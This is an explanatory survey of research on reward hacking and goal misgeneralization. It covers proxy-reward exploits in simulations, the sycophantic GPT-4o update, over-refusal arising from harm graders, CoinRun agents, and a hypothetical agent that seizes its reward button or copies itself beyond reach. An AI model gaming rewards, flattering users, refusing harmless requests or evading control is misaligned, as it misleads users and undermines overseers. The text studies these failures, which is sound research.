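In one example, self-driving cars must merge onto a motorway from a slip road. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) lists the same weights for the proxy and the true reward in this task (1, 1 and 0.1). The only difference is that the proxy uses average speed instead of commuting time. Small networks learned to merge with a slight delay to other traffic. Larger ones stopped their cars on the slip road, so the more numerous cars on the motorway never had to slow down.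 This raised average speed, but it also raised average commuting time because the people on the slip road were stuck.

"Suddenly" in the table means behaviour changed sharply once the network passed a certain size. Pan and colleagues varied the number of parameters by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the world. In the COVID simulation, larger networks imposed restrictions earlier, before the public could see many signs of infection. This kept hospital use and the average severity of the rules low, but caused political damage that the proxy didn't measure.

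The diabetes case is more debatable. Larger networks lowered the patient's risk but used more insulin. Preventing one emergency visit saves $1,350 at the paper's prices, which buys about 4,200 units of insulin at $0.32 each, but the larger networks used more than that. Pan and colleagues count this as a failure because a poorer patient might prefer the cheaper treatment, but many patients would presumably choose the lower risk.

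Checking in advance whether a proxy correlates with the true reward gives little protection. In most of Pan and colleagues' worlds, the two were clearly correlated, even after training. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) retested the traffic, COVID and diabetes worlds and added two others. In all five, the proxy correlated with the true reward under an ordinary starting policy, yet optimising the proxy could still make the true reward worse. A correlation measured on ordinary behaviour is weak evidence about strategies that ordinary drivers never try, such as parking on a slip road.

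### Do more capable agents exploit flaws more?

Pan and colleagues expected exploitation to grow with capability, and later work on language models only partly supports this. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) converted small safety tests built for simpler agents into text. Each test has a visible reward and a hidden one that also reflects safety. Training models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on the visible reward widened the gap between the two rewards, and prompting the models to explore more did not fix it. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) found that visible exploitation appeared in its test environment only above a certain model size.

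*SpecBench* (2026) suggests the opposite. It gives coding agents a specification and a set of visible tests, then checks their programs with hidden tests. Nearly all the models passed the visible tests, but stronger models did better on the hidden ones. The gap between visible and hidden results was therefore smaller for stronger models, though even the strongest had one.

These results are compatible, because a weak programmer can fail hidden tests without having found a clever exploit. *SpecBench* attributes part of the trend to stronger models understanding the intended design better. Pan and colleagues' larger networks had no specification to understand and were trained without the true reward. Extra capability helps when an agent uses it for the intended task, but a flawed reward can give the agent a reason to use it for something else.

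### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. Its fullest explanation is *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

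OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, including ones for correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and also changed how the model used memory and newer data. In its early assessment, OpenAI said that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they had weakened the influence of its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

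Adding a new signal can change which answer training favours, even if the main signal's weight stays the same. Suppose a candid answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.6 on user approval, while a flattering one scores 0.7 and 0.9. Training on the main signal alone favours the candid answer. If the designer adds approval with a weight of 0.5, the candid answer totals 1.10 and the flattering one 1.15, so training now favours the flattering answer. OpenAI's account makes the thumbs signal a likely cause, but doesn't show how much it contributed, because OpenAI has not published its reward weights or a test of each change in isolation.

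The update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and chose to trust the users. The user trial relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback and users' preferences between answers, so it partly measured the same thing as the new reward, and a model that had learned to win approval would naturally pass.

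OpenAI afterwards said it would add tests for sycophancy, block releases over behaviour problems even when the numbers look good, give more weight to hands-on testing and let some users opt in to an early trial. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, called it risky to include thumbs-up data at all.

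### Helpful answers and harmless ones

Developers also want language models to help people without helping anyone do harm. Judges who only label which answer is better have to combine these two goals in their heads. Safe RLHF (2023) instead collected separate judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness. It trained a reward model on the helpfulness judgements and a cost model on the harmlessness judgements, then used a Lagrange multiplier to maximise reward while keeping the average cost below a limit.

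This makes the trade-off explicit, but the policy still depends on the accuracy of both models. The limit also applies to the average cost, so if harmful answers have positive costs and safe ones have negative costs, nine safe answers at −1 can offset one harmful answer at +9.

Errors in the measure of harm can make a model refuse harmless requests (over-refusal). Suppose a helpful answer earns 1 but loses H if an automatic grader flags it as harmful, and a refusal earns 0. The grader flags 90% of answers to dangerous questions about poisons, but also 30% of answers to harmless ones, such as which houseplants are toxic to cats. Answering a dangerous question earns 1 − 0.9H on average, so refusing earns more if H is above 1.11. Answering a harmless question earns 1 − 0.3H on average, which is better than refusing as long as H is below 3.33. A penalty between 1.11 and 3.33 therefore gives the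 right behaviour in both cases, provided that the model can tell the questions apart.

If the grader flags 80% of the harmless answers, the range shrinks to between 1.11 and 1.25. If it flags 90% of both harmless and dangerous answers, no penalty works, because any value that stops the dangerous answers also stops the harmless ones. A developer who sees too many refusals might lower H, but would then get more dangerous answers. With a better grader, the developer could reduce both.

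Developers therefore need to measure both how often a model refuses harmless requests and how often it answers dangerous ones. For example, testing only resistance to malicious instructions would have missed the drop in ordinary task completion that *CorrGRPO* found after GRPO training.

### Better measures, limits and new weights

Adding a measure of something the reward omitted often helps. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) trained image generators on GenEval, a score for including the requested objects. The generators learned to produce simplified pictures, often without backgrounds. Adding a learned score for human preference made the pictures richer, and such shortcuts appeared later and were milder. They could still become dominant with enough training, so the paper recommends stopping early.

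A designer can also cap how much a component contributes. If the robot can earn the doorbell reward only once per delivery, and can observe whether it has already rung, it gains nothing by staying at the door. This works no matter how rare orders are, whereas a smaller reward for every ring would have to be adjusted for each building. In the two-answer example, capping user approval at 0.6 leaves the candid answer at 1.10 and lowers the flattering one to 1.00.

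Finding the right cap is harder for learned rewards, which usually track quality only up to a certain score. Moskovitz and colleagues proposed in 2023 to estimate that score for each reward model and use Lagrange multipliers to keep training from exceeding it. Their method needs a trusted measure of quality to estimate the score, and it can't protect a goal that no reward component covers.

Another kind of limit gives the secondary reward only when the main goal is met, like the conditional length reward for mathematics. Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, compared this with changing the weights. Their models learned easy ways to earn the secondary reward, such as guessing in a few words when it was for brevity, or writing a program that exited immediately when it was for speed. Lowering the secondary weight delayed the loss of correctness but did not prevent it, and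 a weight that worked for one model size failed for another.

With the conditional reward, a 4B model trained for correctness and brevity solved 58.1% of problems in at least one of four attempts, compared with 22.0% when trained on the sum of the two rewards. Its answers were 44% shorter than those of a model trained only for correctness. To decide which reward should come first, Li and colleagues trained briefly on each one alone and chose the one that changed the model least, reasoning that easily exploited rewards cause large changes. This test put correctness first in every setting they tried, but it might fail where the main goal requires a large change in behaviour.

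Changing the weights can still work when every component measures its goal well. In *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) rewarded correct answers, correct format and controlled length equally. Over five steps of training, the total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 while accuracy fell from 25.8% to 9.0%. They then adjusted the weights during training, giving more weight to goals that were lagging, unstable or no longer improving.

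Qwen3-4B averaged 55.9% on three mathematics benchmarks before training, 37.5% after training with equal weights and 60.7% with the changing weights. However, its format score fell from 94.4% with equal weights to 70.2% with the changing weights, and its length score fell from 94.2% to 69.3%. A second model gained 2.7 percentage points in accuracy with almost no loss on the other two goals. Giving the accuracy reward more weight helped because it measured accuracy well. More weight on the vase penalty would not protect the vases in the storeroom until the designer installed a second camera to detect damage there.

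## Do the trained priorities hold in new situations?

Suppose the delivery robot trains in a building where no vase stands on the short route. The designer has set the vase penalty P to 50, but the short route returns 6 whatever P is, because the robot has nothing to break there. A policy that always takes the short route and a policy that takes it only when it is clear of vases both earn the highest possible return. They behave identically in every training episode, so no update favours one over the other at any value of P.

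The robot then moves to a building with vases along the short route. The first policy still takes that route and gets a reward of 6 − 5 = 1 per trip, while the second switches to the long route and gets 1.5. The training reward included the right exchange rate, but the best choice in training never depended on it.

The long route does have vases, so an exploring robot may occasionally break one there and lose 50 points. It could learn from this to avoid vases, or just to avoid the long route. Both lessons fit the rewards, and the network may learn whichever is easier.

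### Moving the coin

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) tested such cases in simple video games in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. In one game, CoinRun, they rewarded agents only for collecting a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. The agents trained on 100,000 generated levels for 200 million steps. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agents still got past enemies and obstacles but generally ignored the coin, because they had learned to head for the end of the level.

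An agent that runs to the right will often hit the coin by accident, so its success rate can make it look as if it learned to seek the coin. In a later test, *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The standard agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at staying alive.

Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem, and more variation helped further. Shah and colleagues varied the coin's position within the rightmost 20% of the level, and their agent then went for coins anywhere. Small amounts of variation helped less in a maze game, where the agent was a mouse trained to find cheese that was always in the top right corner. The mouse went to that corner even after the researchers moved the cheese. Training with the cheese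 spread over a larger area around the corner helped, but the mouse kept relying on location until the area was quite large.

In another maze, the agent earned its reward by reaching a yellow diagonal line. The researchers then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 test runs, so it had learned to follow colour more than shape. Following either one would have earned the reward in training, so this is a failure only if the designer wanted the agent to seek lines.

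A fourth game bears more directly on priorities. The agent collected keys to open chests and was rewarded only for opening chests. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth picking up. When there were instead twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest. The doorbell robot had a similar habit because its designer had wrongly rewarded ringing, but this agent overvalued keys even though its reward was correct.

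### How often the goals must conflict in training

Suppose vases stand on the robot's short route in 1% of its training episodes. With P = 50, a robot that always takes the short route falls 0.5 short of the best return in those episodes, or 0.005 per episode on average. Training could easily stop with an error that small. Raising P to 150 doesn't change the best policy, but it increases the average shortfall to 0.095, which is 19 times as large. A larger penalty can therefore help the robot learn from rare conflicts.

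Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, prove a general version. They scale returns to lie between 0 and 1 and assume that training stops at some policy within ε of the best average return. If the wrong goal leads to different behaviour in at most a fraction ε of training levels, training could stop at a policy that pursues the wrong goal perfectly after deployment. The theorem doesn't establish how likely this is, which depends on what the network learns most easily.

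Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose choosing training levels by regret, the gap between the best possible return in a level and the return the agent gets. A robot that always takes the short route has a regret of 0.5 in levels where vases stand on that route and zero in the others. A program that selects high-regret levels would keep training the robot on the levels with vases in the way until it stopped breaking them. They prove that if a policy's worst-case regret is within ε of the lowest possible, its return will be within ε of the best possible in any mixture of the available levels.

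They tested this in three small grid worlds, varying the share of levels with a conflict from 0.001% to 10%. With ordinary training, agents pursued the intended goal only once the share reached about 10% in two of the worlds and 1% in the third. In CoinRun, 2% was enough. These differences suggest that no single share is safe for every task. In the world where a mouse looks for cheese that is usually in a corner, all the regret-based methods worked at 1%. The strongest version, which was given the best possible return for every level, worked in all three worlds even at 0.001%.

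A designer seldom knows the best possible return. The same method did worse than ordinary training in the world of keys and chests when it had to estimate that return from the agent's own best results. High returns were hard to reach by chance in levels with few chests, so those levels appeared to have little regret. The method also assumes that the reward is correct in the rare levels. It would send the robot to vases on the short route, but the robot would learn nothing from breakages that the camera misses in the storeroom.

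The order of training can also affect an agent's priorities. Brown and Young trained 12 agents to reach one kind of object and 96 to reach one kind and then another, and tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects. What an agent favoured after the first stage tended to persist after the second, even when the two goals had no features in common. If both goals were red, the second stage strengthened the preference for red, and the agent learned less about the new shape. Reversing the two stages could change the final preferences considerably. Training the robot for speed first and adding vases later may therefore produce different priorities from the reverse order, even with the same rewards.

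Brown and Young also found that shape usually guided their agents more than colour did, the opposite of the yellow gem result. Their model of how preferences form during training predicts their agents' choices well, but nobody has shown that it applies to larger systems.

### Does reward become the agent's aim?

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2022 that a trained agent need not aim for reward. A policy-gradient update strengthens whatever computation led to the rewarded action. An agent that ran right and reached a coin becomes more disposed to run right, to approach coins, or both. The network doesn't have to represent reward for this to happen, let alone seek it. On this view, the vase penalty of 50 determined how strongly certain updates changed the robot's network during training. The robot's later caution depends on which features of the situation those updates tied it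 to, not on looking up the penalty when it sees a vase.

The CoinRun agents' behavior fits this account but doesn't prove it. An agent that did aim at reward, and had only ever received it at the end of a level, might also run there. Langosco and colleagues also ran a more informative test. Their agent's critic predicted the highest returns beside the wall at the end of the level, whether or not a coin was there. The researchers then made the wall permeable. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it kept going right and passed through, so the policy wasn't following the agent's own predictions of reward.

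The strongest reply is that training still selects policies by the reward they earn. In a narrow set of levels, running right is good enough. In a sufficiently varied set, every such shortcut fails somewhere, and a capable network that can work out how it is being scored may do best by pursuing the score itself. In the experiments with randomly placed coins, more variation did remove the shortcut. But those experiments can't show whether the agent valued the coin or the reward, because the two always came together and either kind of agent would behave the same in every level.

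In the storeroom, a robot that aims at reward has no reason to protect the vases once it has worked out that the camera doesn't cover them. A robot with a general tendency to avoid knocking things over might protect them anyway.

A related argument concerns agents that keep learning from their own experience, which David Silver and Richard Sutton described in 2025 as the next stage of AI. Such an agent would judge a plan by its learned estimate of the plan's value, because the reward arrives only after it acts. People do something similar when they refuse an addictive drug they have never tried because they place a low value on taking it, even though the drug would be highly rewarding. An agent rewarded whenever someone presses a button might likewise come to value button presses and try to seize the button, without wanting to short the wire behind it.

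This makes some safety researchers pessimistic. Value estimates are least reliable for plans unlike anything the agent has tried. One bad outcome usually corrects the estimate, but the correction comes too late if the plan was to alter the reward function or copy the agent's program somewhere out of reach. They also argue that an agent that cooperates in the 95% of situations where cooperating increases its reward might not cooperate in the other 5%. Designers who fix each fault as it appears would get good results for a long time, until an agent became capable enough to anticipate the fixes and plan around them.

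However, developers can penalise lying and cheating just as they reward correct answers, and they have a commercial reason to do so, since an agent that cheats is less useful. An agent that learns constantly also soon becomes familiar with most new situations. These replies are good for faults that someone notices and can reverse, but weaker for damage that doesn't affect the reward and for actions that cannot be undone. The pessimistic argument also applies less to current language models, as its supporters accept, because much of those models' behaviour comes from imitating human writing.

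### Language models with two levels to keep steady

In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) gave two small models from 2024, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, simple tasks that lasted 100 steps, with ten runs per model. At each step, the model read the current state, the full history and a separate reward for each goal, then answered with one or two numbers. In one task, it had to keep a level near a target despite random changes. It earned a reward of 1 for each unit it added, but whenever the level was more than 10 units from the target, it lost 10 for each unit of that distance. Both models mostly kept the level near the target.

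With two independent levels to maintain, both models sometimes pushed one far above its target. In one run, GPT-4o mini kept both levels close to target for about 40 steps, then began adding to the second at almost every step and left it 227 units too high. In another, it kept raising the amount it added, usually by five units, until it was adding 325 units per step to a level nearly 11,000 above target. On that last step, it earned 325 points for consumption and lost about 110,000 for the excess.

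A third task had two resources with diminishing rewards, a limit of 10 units per step and a penalty for imbalance. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku put all 10 units into the first resource from the 11th step on. On the last step, those units earned about 0.9 points, compared with the 6.3 they would have earned in the second resource, and the penalty for imbalance was 460 points. Telling the models to balance the two resources helped but did not prevent such failures.

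*BioBlue* gives no overall failure rates. Pihlakas and Kuriakose looked for patterns by hand and printed selected examples, and they report that some runs went well throughout. They suggest that developers may have trained these models on weighted sums, which can favour extremes. But even a plain sum of the rewards in the prompt was very negative in the runaway case, so a model that maximised that sum would have stopped early. The regular increments better fit another of their suggestions, that the model was continuing the pattern of its own recent answers.

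### When written principles conflict

Developers also state priorities in documents that describe how a model should behave. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, generated more than 300,000 requests that set two reasonable values against each other. In one, a user about to address a company's board wants a paragraph promising, with no caveats, that moving to the cloud will halve IT costs. The researchers gave the requests to 12 models: five from Anthropic, five from OpenAI, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4. Another model rated how strongly each answer favoured each value, from 0 to 6. In more than 70,000 cases, the answers differed substantially across most of the models.

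They then checked the five OpenAI models against OpenAI's published specification, using 1,000 requests from each of three groups. Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, which was one of the five, judged the answers by majority vote. An answer failed if the judges found it non-compliant or ambiguous.

| Requests | At least one model failed | All five failed |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 23.9% | 1.1% |
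| High disagreement among all 12 models | 60.7% | 3.6% |
| High disagreement among the OpenAI models | 82.1% | 5.1% |

The last column is more informative because when five models give very different answers, at least one should usually comply, unless the principles themselves conflict or are unclear. Zhang and colleagues found both problems when they read such cases. The judges are a weakness, since any two agreed only about 70% of the time, partly because they interpreted the principles differently.

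A specification that asks for both honesty and helpfulness without ranking them doesn't set the exchange rate between them, just as the building without vases didn't set one for the robot's goals. *Mind the Gap* (2026), drawing on earlier work, notes that the people and algorithms who rank a model's answers must use their own discretion to settle such conflicts. Zhang and colleagues still found consistent differences between developers. For example, Claude models tended to put ethical responsibility first, while OpenAI's models and Grok favoured efficiency.

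Neither these results nor those of Pihlakas and Kuriakose show which rewards the developers used. A preference for efficiency could come from a large weight in the reward, from the model's initial training text, or from the order of its training stages. A developer could separate these causes by training several copies of a model, varying only one reward weight, and giving them all the same conflicting requests.
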